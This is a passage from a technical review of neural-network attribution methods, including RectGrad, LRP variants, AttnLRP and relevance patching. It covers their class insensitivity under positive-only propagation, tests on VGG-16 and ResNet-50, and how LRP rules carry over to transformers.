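In LRP, the fractions in Z depend only on the forward pass, so the same matrix applies to any relevance passed down from the layer above. RectGrad has no such fixed matrix, because the set of units that exceed its threshold changes with the gradient. RectGrad also keeps the signs of negative weights when it passes the gradient back. Its backward pass is therefore not a product of non-negative matrices, and the rank-one theorem doesn't apply to it.

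Its failure resembles the one that Nie and colleagues proved for Guided Backpropagation, in which the map reproduces the input image. A network with four hidden units and the input x = (1, 0) shows how this happens:

| Hidden unit | Weights from the input | Output weight for class 1 | Output weight for class 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | 2 | −2 |
| B | (1, 1) | −1 | 1 |
| C | (1, −1) | 1 | −1 |
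| D | (1, −1) | −2 | 2 |

Every unit has an activation of 1, so its importance score equals its output weight. The map is the sum of the input weights of all open units, each multiplied by the unit's output weight. The next table shows the map before RectGrad's final step, which multiplies it by the pixel values.

| Rule | Map for class 1 | Map for class 2 | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | (0, 2) | (0, −2) | −1 |
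| Guided Backpropagation, or RectGrad with a threshold of 0 | (3, 1) | (3, −1) | 0.8 |
| RectGrad with a threshold of 1.5 | (2, 2) | (2, −2) | 0 |
| Absolute value of the product above 1.5 | (0, 4) | (0, −4) | −1 |

(Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones.)

An active unit's weights must point at least roughly towards the input, because otherwise the ReLU would have switched the unit off. A sum of these weight vectors with only positive coefficients therefore resembles the input, whichever class it is supposed to explain. In the plain gradient, positive and negative coefficients cancel this common part and leave the difference between the classes.

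In this example, the higher threshold separates the classes better only because a single unit remains open, so the result is weak evidence for RectGrad. In a wide layer, many units exceed the threshold and their individual directions average out.

In *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) prove that maps from RectGrad, Guided Backpropagation and the z+ rule all approximate the input in a random network with one hidden layer and enough units. The weights need only have an average of zero and no preferred direction. Nie and colleagues had proved a similar result, but their proof assumes a normal distribution, and Kim and colleagues were right that it doesn't cover RectGrad.

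This is enough because of symmetry. If the weights point equally in all directions, the weights of units above a positive threshold are spread evenly around the direction of the input, so their components perpendicular to the input cancel. The absolute-value rule in the last row of the table lets through as many negative coefficients as positive ones, so the component along the input cancels as well.

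For deeper networks, Zheng and colleagues prove that a backward signal resembling a layer's activations gives a map closer to the input than a random signal does, assuming the units' weight vectors are orthogonal and equally long. In VGG-16, the maps became more similar to the input with each additional layer that used a positive-only rule. The effect was weaker in the trained network than in a random one, probably because the trained weights were further from orthogonal. The trained network's map of a bird kept the bird's outline but lost the leaves and branches behind it. Positive-only maps of trained networks therefore contain some information about what the network filters out, even if they contain little about the class.

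### Tests on VGG-16 and ResNet-50

Sixt and colleagues tested two large ImageNet classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, and a small six-layer CIFAR-10 network. They used 200 validation images and set RectGrad's percentile to q = 98, as Kim and colleagues recommended.

First they compared the map for the correct class with the map for a random class, using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images. The methods that failed scored very close to 1, while the others scored between 0.4 and 0.8. In one example, the z+ rule's maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" in the same photograph looked identical.

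The parameter randomisation test split the methods into the same two groups. Maps from the failing methods stayed similar even after some of the convolutional layers had random weights. With the z+ rule, randomising the last layer sometimes reversed the sign of the whole map, so Sixt and colleagues also compared the original with the inverted map and used the higher similarity. Without this correction, a change of sign alone could have been mistaken for sensitivity to the weights.

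Their third test measures the convergence directly. They replaced the relevance at an upper layer with two different random vectors, propagated both down, and calculated the cosine similarity of the results at each layer. A value of 1 means the map no longer depends on the relevance at the upper layer. All the methods they tested except LRP-0, DeepLIFT and, to a lesser extent, LRP-αβ with α = 5 and β = 4 reached at least 0.99. Even in the small network, the median for the z+ rule differed from 1 by less than one millionth.

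DeepLIFT also treats positive and negative contributions separately, but unlike the z+ rule, it lets positive relevance become negative and negative relevance become positive as it passes through negative weights. When Sixt and colleagues removed this exchange and changed nothing else, DeepLIFT converged too. This is good evidence that the interaction between the signs preserves information from the later layers.

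LRP-αβ still converged with the popular values α = 2 and β = 1, even though these pass back some negative relevance. With α = 5 and β = 4 it converged less in VGG-16, though still considerably in ResNet-50, and the maps were noisier. It seems hard to remove the noise, as positive-only rules do, without also removing information about the class.

Most pictures in ImageNet and CIFAR-10 show one kind of object, so a map that outlines the main object looks right even if it would look the same for every class. The CIFAR-10 benchmarks in which RectGrad did well have the same weakness. This helps explain why users hadn't noticed the problem. Sixt and colleagues mention that it may matter less when predicting Alzheimer's disease from brain scans, where local features can be enough and the same image contains little conflicting evidence for another class.

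### Letting large negative products through

In *Rethinking Positive Aggregation and Propagation of Gradients in Gradient-based Saliency Methods*, Khakzar, Baselizadeh and Navab (2020) tested positive-only propagation by removing it from three methods. Their modified RectGrad compares the absolute value of activation × gradient with the threshold, so a unit with a large negative product can also pass its gradient back. They compared Guided Backpropagation with the plain gradient, which also passes back negative gradients, and the positive-only limit of LRP-γ with LRP-0.

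For each PASCAL VOC 2007 image, they made one map explaining VGG-16's highest-scoring class and another explaining its lowest-scoring class, then calculated the correlation between the two maps. A correlation near 1 means that the map hardly depends on the class. They also played the pointing game on images that contained several kinds of object. In this game, a map scores a hit if its brightest point lies on an object of the class it explains.

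A class-insensitive method can still score hits by always pointing at the largest object. To detect this, Khakzar and colleagues added a restricted version of the test that uses the map for the top class to locate every object in the image. If the maps differ between classes, accuracy should fall.

| Method | Correlation between classes | Pointing game, % | Restricted game, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| RectGrad | 0.99 | 51.2 | 50.0 |
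| RectGrad, absolute values | 0.72 | 59.5 | 53.8 |
| LRP-γ, infinite γ | 0.99 | 50.6 | 50.0 |
| LRP-0 | 0.59 | 51.1 | 44.2 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.99 | 48.7 | 47.5 |
| Plain gradient | 0.44 | 52.7 | 45.1 |

All three positive-only methods had a correlation of 0.99 and lost at most 1.2 percentage points in the restricted game. Their counterparts had lower correlations and lost between 5.7 and 7.6 points. In a randomisation test on 1,000 ImageNet images, the positive-only maps again hardly changed, while those of their counterparts changed more.

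Kim and colleagues had rejected the absolute-value rule for RectGrad, but the absolute-value version was the most accurate of the six methods in the pointing game.

The counterparts depend less on the positive sign, but they don't necessarily distinguish classes well. Khakzar and colleagues note that even the plain gradient's maps looked similar across classes for many images. The correlation also compares the directions of edges in the two maps, so it can stay fairly high if both maps contain the same outlines. For comparison, GradCAM had a correlation of only 0.03, which rose to 0.69 when Khakzar and colleagues made it ignore the signs before combining the features of the last convolutional layer.

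### The adversarial-image test

Kim and colleagues claimed that RectGrad is at least as class-sensitive as the methods they compared it with. Their evidence came from adversarial images, in which they changed each pixel so slightly that the picture looked the same but the network predicted a different class. A method that only reconstructs the image should give nearly the same map for the original and the altered image.

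In the main examples, RectGrad's maps changed a lot, and Kim and colleagues judged that only its maps matched the predicted classes. In other examples, RectGrad's maps barely changed, but the other methods' maps barely changed either. Kim and colleagues suggested that the alteration might have changed few ReLU activations in those cases.

Altering the image in this test changes both the predicted class and the activations throughout the network, so different units exceed RectGrad's threshold. Because so few units exceed it at q = 98, small changes near the threshold could considerably alter which ones are selected. A changed map therefore doesn't show that RectGrad distinguishes between classes. Showing this requires keeping the image the same and changing only the class, as Sixt and colleagues and Khakzar and colleagues did.

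The two results are compatible because RectGrad can react strongly to small changes in an image and still give nearly the same map for every class of that image. Kim and colleagues could have separated the effect of changing the image from the effect of changing the class by computing maps for both classes on both versions of each image.

### Does multiplying by the input cause the insensitivity?

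Guided Backpropagation's maps barely change when a network's weights become random, even though the method doesn't multiply by the input. LRP-0's maps do change, despite that multiplication. Both results count against Brocki and Chung's suggestion that multiplying by the pixel values explains why some maps barely change, which is plausible because the pixel values stay the same when the weights are randomized.

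The correlations between classes that Khakzar and colleagues measured allow a rough comparison of the two influences:

| Signals passed back | Without multiplication by the input | With multiplication by the input |
|---|---|---|
| Positive and negative | 0.44 (plain gradient) | 0.59 (LRP-0) |
| Positive only | 0.99 (Guided Backpropagation) | 0.99 (LRP-γ, infinite γ) |

Multiplication raises the correlation by 0.15 when negative signals can pass. Passing back only positive signals raises it by 0.55 without multiplication and by 0.40 with it. So multiplication probably adds to the insensitivity but isn't the main cause.

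Multiplying by the input can lose more information about the class, as the four-unit example shows. Guided Backpropagation gives (3, 1) for one class and (3, −1) for the other. Multiplying by the input (1, 0) turns both into (3, 0), because they differ only at the second pixel, where the input is zero.

Zheng and colleagues also show RectGrad maps made without the final multiplication and cut, as Brocki and Chung recommend. These maps still resemble the photograph when the network's weights are random. Leaving out the last step can make a black square visible, but it doesn't make the map specific to a class.

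### What mixed LRP rules restore

Sixt and colleagues also tested the combination of rules that Kohlbrenner and colleagues recommend, which applies LRP-0 to the fully connected layers near the output and LRP-αβ to the layers below. They tested it with α = 1 and α = 2.

In VGG-16, which has three fully connected layers, randomizing the weights did change the maps, but mostly by making some areas stronger and others weaker. The detail within each area stayed the same. This is because, by the convergence measure, the relevance vectors remained distinct in the fully connected layers and began to align as soon as LRP-αβ was applied.

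This fits the good localisation scores that Kohlbrenner and colleagues reported for VGG-16. A map scores better when more of its relevance falls inside the box around a dog, and the upper layers can still bring this about. The map doesn't need to show which features of the dog mattered. A mixed-rule map can therefore show an object's rough position reliably and still be misleading about its details.

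The combination didn't solve the problem in ResNet-50, which has only one fully connected layer. Below that layer, the network averages each feature over the whole image, so the backward pass starts with the same gradient vector at every position. The last convolutional layers also work on a grid of only 7 × 7 positions, so a few 3 × 3 filters are enough to mix information from across the whole image.

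Two other repairs compare classes. Contrastive LRP subtracts the map for all other classes from the map for the chosen one. Contrastive Excitation Backpropagation, a variant of the z+ rule, introduces negative fractions into the last layer. Both increase class sensitivity, but Sixt and colleagues point out that the layers below still converge. Contrastive LRP can therefore only magnify a small remaining difference, and Contrastive Excitation Backpropagation would fail again in a network with more fully connected layers.

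These experiments don't establish how LRP-γ behaves with a moderate γ, because Khakzar and colleagues tested only the two extremes of γ and Sixt and colleagues didn't include the method. A moderate γ keeps some negative fractions, so the rank-one theorem doesn't apply, but the results for LRP-αβ suggest that a few negative fractions may not be enough.

### Are the randomisation tests fair?

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the choice of task can confound the randomisation test. If a picture contains a single object on a plain background, both trained and random networks have little else to respond to. Similar maps may then reflect the picture rather than a fault in the method. This objection is weaker against the pointing game, where pictures contain several kinds of object and the correct map should move from one to another.

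Alexander Binder and co-workers raised a different objection in 2023. As Zheng and colleagues summarise it, randomising the upper layers preserves the scale of the activations below, so units with large activations still contribute strongly. For example, if two units have activations of 10 and 0.1 and receive random weights of 0.5 and −2, they contribute 5 and −0.2, and the first unit still dominates. An accurate map of contributions should therefore keep some of its structure after randomisation, and high similarity between the maps before and after isn't necessarily a failure.

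The signs, however, can change. If the first weight is −0.5 instead of 0.5, the contribution changes from 5 to −5, and a method that records both signs would show this reversal. The argument therefore justifies some similarity in the size of the attributions, but not an identical signed map for every class.

Zheng and colleagues doubt that large activations are the explanation. They started the backward pass from either the largest 10% of a layer's activations or the smallest 10% of the non-zero ones. When they started in the upper layers, both kinds of map resembled the input about equally. Rank-one convergence also predicts this for the z+ rule, since the starting signal should hardly affect the pattern.

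Zheng and colleagues present another experiment as evidence against the rank-one account. Instead of randomising the upper layers of VGG-16, they removed most of the connections, keeping only 0.25% of the input neurons in the linear layer, and the maps lost much of their content. They conclude that removing connections destroys the alignment with the input, while randomising the weights preserves it. The result supports their alignment account but doesn't refute the theorem of Sixt and colleagues, because removing most of the connections can create the zero or orthogonal columns that the theorem excludes. The two accounts also complement each other, since the alignment account covers RectGrad and Guided Backpropagation, which the rank-one theorem doesn't.

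Zheng and colleagues interpret positive-only maps as showing the input information a network uses, not as scoring individual pixels. This interpretation fits the evidence better than the usual one, but accepting it means accepting that the map can't explain why the network chose one class over another.

Binder and colleagues offer a further explanation in their work on value bounds, which appeared in the Findings track of the CVPR conference in 2026. They prove that for LRP-αβ in a network with n layers, the possible attributions of a pixel span at most

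2^(n−1) · (1 + 2β) · (1 + β)^(n−1)

times the score if β is above zero, and at most the score itself if β is zero. Binder and colleagues liken this independence from the weights to gradient clipping, which limits the size of gradients during training, and say that it explains why LRP maps react so little to randomised weights.

The bound is useful for β = 0, but it grows very quickly for other values. With β = 1 and 16 layers, it is about 3.2 billion times the score, which is too large to matter in practice. More importantly, limiting the size of the attributions does not constrain their pattern. Two maps could satisfy the bound even if one put all the relevance on the left half of an image and the other put it all on the right. The randomisation test compares patterns, so rank-one convergence is the better explanation.

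The supplement to the same paper offers better evidence in LRP's defence. Binder and colleagues removed the highest-ranked parts of 1,000 ImageNet images and measured how quickly the networks' outputs fell. The maps did worse when β was too high or γ too low, settings that give negative contributions more influence. Positive contributions therefore help to find pixels on which the output depends. But ImageNet images usually show one main object, and removing it lowers the output even if the map would have looked the same for another class.

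## Do the assumptions hold for transformers?

RectGrad and the common LRP rules suit networks whose hidden activations are never negative and whose signals pass through fixed weights. Transformers meet neither condition. Researchers have therefore written new LRP rules for them, but most of these rules still use zero as the baseline.

A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words in text and small square patches in images. It represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding. In each layer, an attention step moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes each token separately with weighted sums and a nonlinearity. Both steps add their results to the token's list, which is called the residual stream.

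### What zero means for a word

Unlike a pixel value of zero, which represents a definite colour, a zero coordinate in a word's embedding has no definite meaning. The network learns the coordinates during training, and they can be positive or negative. Gradient × input multiplies each coordinate by its gradient and adds the products to get the token's score. This score estimates how much the output would fall if an all-zero vector, which doesn't represent a word, replaced the embedding.

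RectGrad's final cut, which sets negative values to 0, is ambiguous for transformers because we can apply it before or after adding the products for a token's coordinates. Suppose a token has two coordinates, with products 3 and −4. If we add first, the token gets −1, which the cut turns into 0. If we cut first, it gets 3.

As with pixels, a constant shift can also change the scores. Many transformers add a position embedding to each word embedding to encode the word's position. If we subtract 0.2 from one coordinate of every word embedding and add 0.2 to the same coordinate of every position embedding, the sums and all the outputs stay the same. Suppose that coordinate has a word part of 0.2, a position part of 0.3 and a gradient of 2. The shift changes the product of the gradient and the word part from 0.4 to 0. Multiplying the gradient by the sum of the two parts avoids this, since the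 result is 1 both before and after the shift.

The problem is more familiar when the inputs are measurements. To explain forecasting models, *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) writes LRP as the input times a modified gradient and averages the absolute relevances as a substitute for the squared gradient. A temperature of 20 °C is 293 kelvin, so switching to kelvin would make the product of input and gradient about 15 times as large, even in a network adjusted to give the same forecasts. Standardising the data first removes this difference, but zero then means the average temperature.

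The first layer of an image transformer computes weighted sums of pixel values, so pixels stored as zero can still receive no relevance. This happens in *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024), which used LRP-γ in this layer.

### Negative activations

Transformer MLPs often use GELU or SiLU instead of ReLU. GELU multiplies the pre-activation z by Φ(z), the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. SiLU multiplies z by a similar curve. Both resemble ReLU for large values but dip below zero when z is negative. At z = −1, a GELU unit outputs about −0.16.

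This changes the meaning of RectGrad's test, which compares activation × gradient with a threshold. Here the threshold is 0.5:

| Activation | Gradient | Product | RectGrad | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2 | 1.6 | passes | passes |
| 0.8 | −2 | −1.6 | blocks | blocks |
| −0.16 | 5 | −0.8 | blocks | blocks |
| −0.16 | −5 | 0.8 | passes | blocks |

In a ReLU network, a positive product means the unit is active and a higher activation would raise the score. In the last row, a higher activation would lower the score, but the product is still positive because the unit's slightly negative output raises the score compared with an output of zero.

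RectGrad's formula also passes the gradient on to the pre-activation unchanged. That is correct for an active ReLU, whose slope is 1, but GELU's slope at z = −1 is about −0.08, so the gradient below the unit in the last row should be about 0.4, not −5. A version of RectGrad for transformers would have to multiply the gradient by the slope. It would also have to account for GELU units that output zero at z = 0, which still pass on half the gradient because their slope there is 0.5.

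The z+ rule, which passes on only positive contributions, has two formulas that agree only if activations are never negative. Suppose a unit receives these inputs from GELU units:

| Activation | Weight | Contribution | Share if we keep positive products | Share if we keep positive weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1 | 1.2 | 60% | 150% |
| −0.16 | −5 | 0.8 | 40% | 0% |
| −0.1 | 4 | −0.4 | 0% | −50% |

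In transformers, the version of the z+ rule that keeps positive weights gives misleading shares, as it does with negative pixel values. The rank-one theorem explains why z+ maps look alike for every class. It requires non-negative shares, so it applies only to the version that keeps positive products.

A GELU unit can pass down relevance even when its pre-activation is negative, whereas a ReLU unit can't. Achtibat and colleagues therefore use the version of LRP-γ that allows for pre-activations of either sign.

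For the nonlinearity, LRP uses the identity rule, which gives all of an activation's relevance to its pre-activation. In terms of gradients, this replaces GELU's slope with the ratio of output to input, Φ(z). At z = −1, the ratio is 0.16 and the slope is −0.08, so they have opposite signs. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early LRP implementations for transformers left out the MLPs and used LRP rules only in the attention blocks.

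### Normalisation and attention

Transformers repeatedly normalise each token's list by dividing it by a measure of its overall size. LayerNorm, a common version, subtracts the mean first. Doubling every coordinate therefore leaves the result unchanged, which is a problem for gradient × input. For example, dividing the list (3, 4) by its root mean square gives about (0.85, 1.13). For the first output, the products of gradient and input are about 0.54 and −0.54, which add up to zero instead of 0.85.

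BERT normalises each token's embedding before its first layer. If we apply gradient × input to the embeddings before this normalisation, every token's score is almost zero.

As a remedy, Ameen Ali and co-workers proposed in 2022 to treat the divisor as a constant. All the relevance of the output 0.85 then goes to the coordinate 3. Achtibat and colleagues derive the same rule from deep Taylor decomposition, with zero as the reference point. As with the rules for pixels, the derivation depends on the choice of that point.

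Attention presents a different difficulty because it multiplies two signals that both depend on the input:

A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) and O = AV

Each number in a query, key or value is a weighted sum of the numbers that represent a token. The attention weights, which are computed from the queries and keys, determine how much of each token's value goes into the output. If an attention weight of 0.5 multiplies a value of 4, the result is 2. Gradient × input credits 2 to each factor, for a total of 4, which is twice the result and so violates conservation.

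Achtibat and colleagues halve the credit, so each factor gets 1. They justify this with Shapley values, a game-theory method for dividing a joint result. They use a baseline of zero, and setting either factor to zero removes the whole product, so the method gives them equal shares.

For the softmax, let x_i be its inputs (the logits), s_i the attention weights it produces and r_i the relevance that reaches those weights. The AttnLRP rule is

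R_i = x_i · (r_i − s_i · Σ_j r_j)

Adding a constant to every logit doesn't change the attention weights, but it changes R_i, the relevance each logit receives. With logits of 2 and 0, the weights are 0.88 and 0.12. If all the relevance is on the first weight, so that r = (1, 0), the logits receive 0.24 and 0. Subtracting 2 from both logits leaves the weights the same, but the logits, now 0 and −2, receive 0 and 0.24.

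This affects only the relevance of the logits themselves. The tokens' relevance stays the same because the rule for the layer below divides by the logit again.

This division works only if a logit of zero gets no relevance. Earlier softmax rules conserved relevance exactly but can assign relevance to a logit of zero, and the next step then divides that relevance by a number close to zero. In an example with the language model LLaMA 2-7b, such rules produced relevances of up to 10¹⁵, while AttnLRP's stayed between −4 and 4. AttnLRP avoids the problem by letting a constant term absorb part of the relevance. Assigning no relevance to zeros, which hides dark pixels at the input, therefore keeps the calculation stable inside the network.

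### How well AttnLRP works

Achtibat and colleagues removed tokens or pixels from most to least relevant, and again in the reverse order, and measured the area between the two output curves. For the language model Mixtral 8x7b, they instead counted how often the most relevant token was in the correct answer to a question. Higher is better in every column.

| Method | Image transformer ViT-B-16 | LLaMA 2-7b, film reviews | LLaMA 2-7b, Wikipedia | Mixtral 8x7b, questions |
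|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.56 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.54 | 1.23 | 4.05 | 0.68 |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 2.60 | 1.61 | 9.79 | 0.91 |
| CP-LRP with LRP-ε | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 | 0.50 |
| CP-LRP with LRP-γ | 6.06 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 | 0.96 |

CP-LRP is the method of Ali and co-workers, which treats the attention weights as constants and passes relevance only through the values.

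The test removed tokens or pixels by setting them to zero, which favours methods with a zero baseline. But gradient × input has the same baseline and did poorly, so the baseline can't explain AttnLRP's lead. In the image transformer, almost all the improvement over the original CP-LRP came from LRP-γ, and the new attention rules added only 0.13. LRP-γ gives more weight to positive contributions, which can make maps less class-sensitive, but the test doesn't compare maps for different classes.

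You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, criticise the rule for products because its result depends on the order of multiplication. For 2 × 3 × 4 = 24, the rule gives:

| Order | Relevance of 2 | Relevance of 3 | Relevance of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2 × 3) × 4 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| 2 × (3 × 4) | 12 | 6 | 6 |

They then built two small attention networks without a softmax, which computed the same function but multiplied their matrices in a different order. On handwritten digits, the AttnLRP maps of the two networks had a correlation of only 0.79. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) proposes software that applies LRP to each elementary operation automatically. With such software, two programs for the same network could produce different maps if they order the operations differently.

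You and colleagues also compared the methods with leave-one-out scores, which measure how much the output changes when one token is removed. On BERT, CP-LRP correlated better with these scores than AttnLRP did for short film-review sentences (0.52 versus 0.22), but the two were nearly equal for full-length reviews (0.26 and 0.25). When they removed several tokens in order of relevance, AttnLRP did slightly better on the short sentences and CP-LRP on the long reviews.

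These results don't directly contradict those of Achtibat et al., because You et al. tested a different model and hid tokens from the attention step instead of setting their embeddings to zero. Together, the two studies support treating normalisation separately, but leave open whether relevance should pass through the softmax.

Neither study includes RectGrad, so its problems with GELU units follow from the formulas, not from an experiment on transformers. The reported comparisons also don't vary the size or origin of the embeddings. Moving a constant from the word embeddings to the position embeddings, as in the example above, would be a simple test because the network's outputs wouldn't change.

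### Does position count as an input?

Without information about position, attention would treat "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" as the same collection of words. *Revisiting LRP* (Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues, 2025) therefore argues that position is part of the input and should receive relevance too.

When a transformer adds position embeddings to word embeddings, one proposed LRP rule divides each coordinate's relevance in proportion to the two parts. If the word part is 0.2, the position part is 0.3 and the relevance is 1, the word gets 0.4 and the position gets 0.6. Reporting only the word's share violates conservation. In three sizes of DeiT, an image transformer, position accounted for 9% to 22% of the relevance. However, these percentages depend on how training happened to divide each sum between its two parts.

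Many language models instead use rotary encoding, which rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position. In every layer, Bakish and colleagues assign half the relevance of the rotated queries and keys to position. They then add up the positive values from all layers and combine them with the positive relevance of the embedding.

To show that ignoring position can be misleading, they construct a small attention layer whose output depends only on position. Standard LRP gives every token a score of zero. But their calculation leaves out the softmax, which would make the attention weights add up to 1. Since every token has the same value b, the output would then be b regardless of position, and zeros would be correct. Even without the softmax, zero is the right score for the words, because changing them doesn't affect the output. The example shows only that relevance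 scores for words can't show the influence of their order.

The experimental gains were mostly modest. Bakish and colleagues added or removed tokens in order of relevance for a LLaMA 2-7B model fine-tuned on film reviews. In the table, "activation" is the area under the output curve (higher is better), and "error" is the area under the squared-error curve (lower is better).

| Method | Adding: activation | Adding: error | Removing: activation | Removing: error |
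|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.779 | 7.629 | 0.777 | 6.548 |
| Position only | 0.771 | 6.792 | 0.771 | 6.823 |
| Words and position | 0.796 | 6.521 | 0.790 | 6.325 |
| Words and position, without separate positive sums per layer | 0.759 | 7.124 | 0.758 | 7.158 |

The last row is worse than AttnLRP on three of the four measures. The advantage therefore depends on how the method adds up relevance across layers as well as on including position. For the smaller Tiny-LLaMA, the paper claims that the error fell by 51%, but that was with the map of position alone. The combined map reduced it by 39%.

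Relevance maps based on position alone did nearly as well as AttnLRP, and Bakish and colleagues take this as evidence that position carries an important signal. With rotary encoding, however, positional relevance comes from queries and keys, which also depend on the word. A high "positional" score can therefore mean that the word at that position mattered.

### Relevance patching

Researchers also use LRP to find the parts of a language model that produce a particular behaviour. For example, the prompt "Then, Tom and Anna went to the shop. Tom gave a book to" should continue with "Anna". In a second prompt, the names swap roles. Activation patching copies one component's activation from the second run into the first and measures how the output changes. This tests each component directly but needs a separate run for each one.

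Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once by multiplying the difference between the two activations by the gradient. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, replace the gradient with the LRP coefficient c, which is the relevance of a component divided by its activation:

estimated effect = (a_second − a_first) · c

Relevance patching uses a second prompt as the baseline instead of zero, so a component whose activation is zero in the first run can still get a nonzero score.

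They compared both estimates with activation patching on 100 pairs of prompts. The table shows the correlations for four of the eight models, rounded to two decimal places, with attribution patching first and relevance patching second:

| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.75 / 0.97 | 0.98 / 0.96 | 0.20 / 0.99 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.74 / 0.85 | 0.46 / 0.97 | 0.01 / 0.96 |
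| Gemma2-2B | 0.39 / 0.77 | 0.94 / 0.96 | 0.91 / 0.95 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 / 0.55 | 0.40 / 0.57 | 0.47 / 0.62 |

Relevance patching was better in every case except the attention outputs of GPT-2 small. For the weighted sums in the GPT-2 models, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used LRP-0, which is the same as the ordinary gradient, and they used no special rule for attention. The whole improvement therefore comes from treating the normalisation divisor and the factor Φ(z) in GELU as constants. It did not require positive-only propagation or multiplication by the activation itself.

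The results for Qwen2-7B, the largest model, are much weaker. Correlation also doesn't measure scale, so estimates that were all exactly ten times too large would still have a correlation of 1 with the true values. The method also requires a suitable second prompt, which may not exist for free-form text.

In a separate test on subject–verb agreement in the small model Pythia-70M, relevance patching found groups of internal features that reproduced the model's behaviour about as well as those found by Integrated Gradients. Relevance patching needed two forward passes and one backward pass, while Integrated Gradients repeated its calculation over ten steps.

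Other applications use relevance without a second prompt. *CRANE* (2026) scores MLP neurons in multilingual models to find those that matter for a particular language, and *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) scores tokens while the model is running. Both use the AttnLRP rules. Zero is a more natural baseline for a neuron than for a token, because an MLP neuron whose activation is zero adds nothing to the residual stream.

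Achtibat and colleagues tried such an intervention on Phi-1.5, a small language model that completed "Ice bears live in the" with "Arctic". AttnLRP identified a relevant neuron that responds to texts about cold. When they switched it off and strongly amplified a neuron associated with sweets, the model continued with "sweet, sugary treats of the candy store". Because they changed both neurons at once, this example doesn't show how much the first one contributed to "Arctic".
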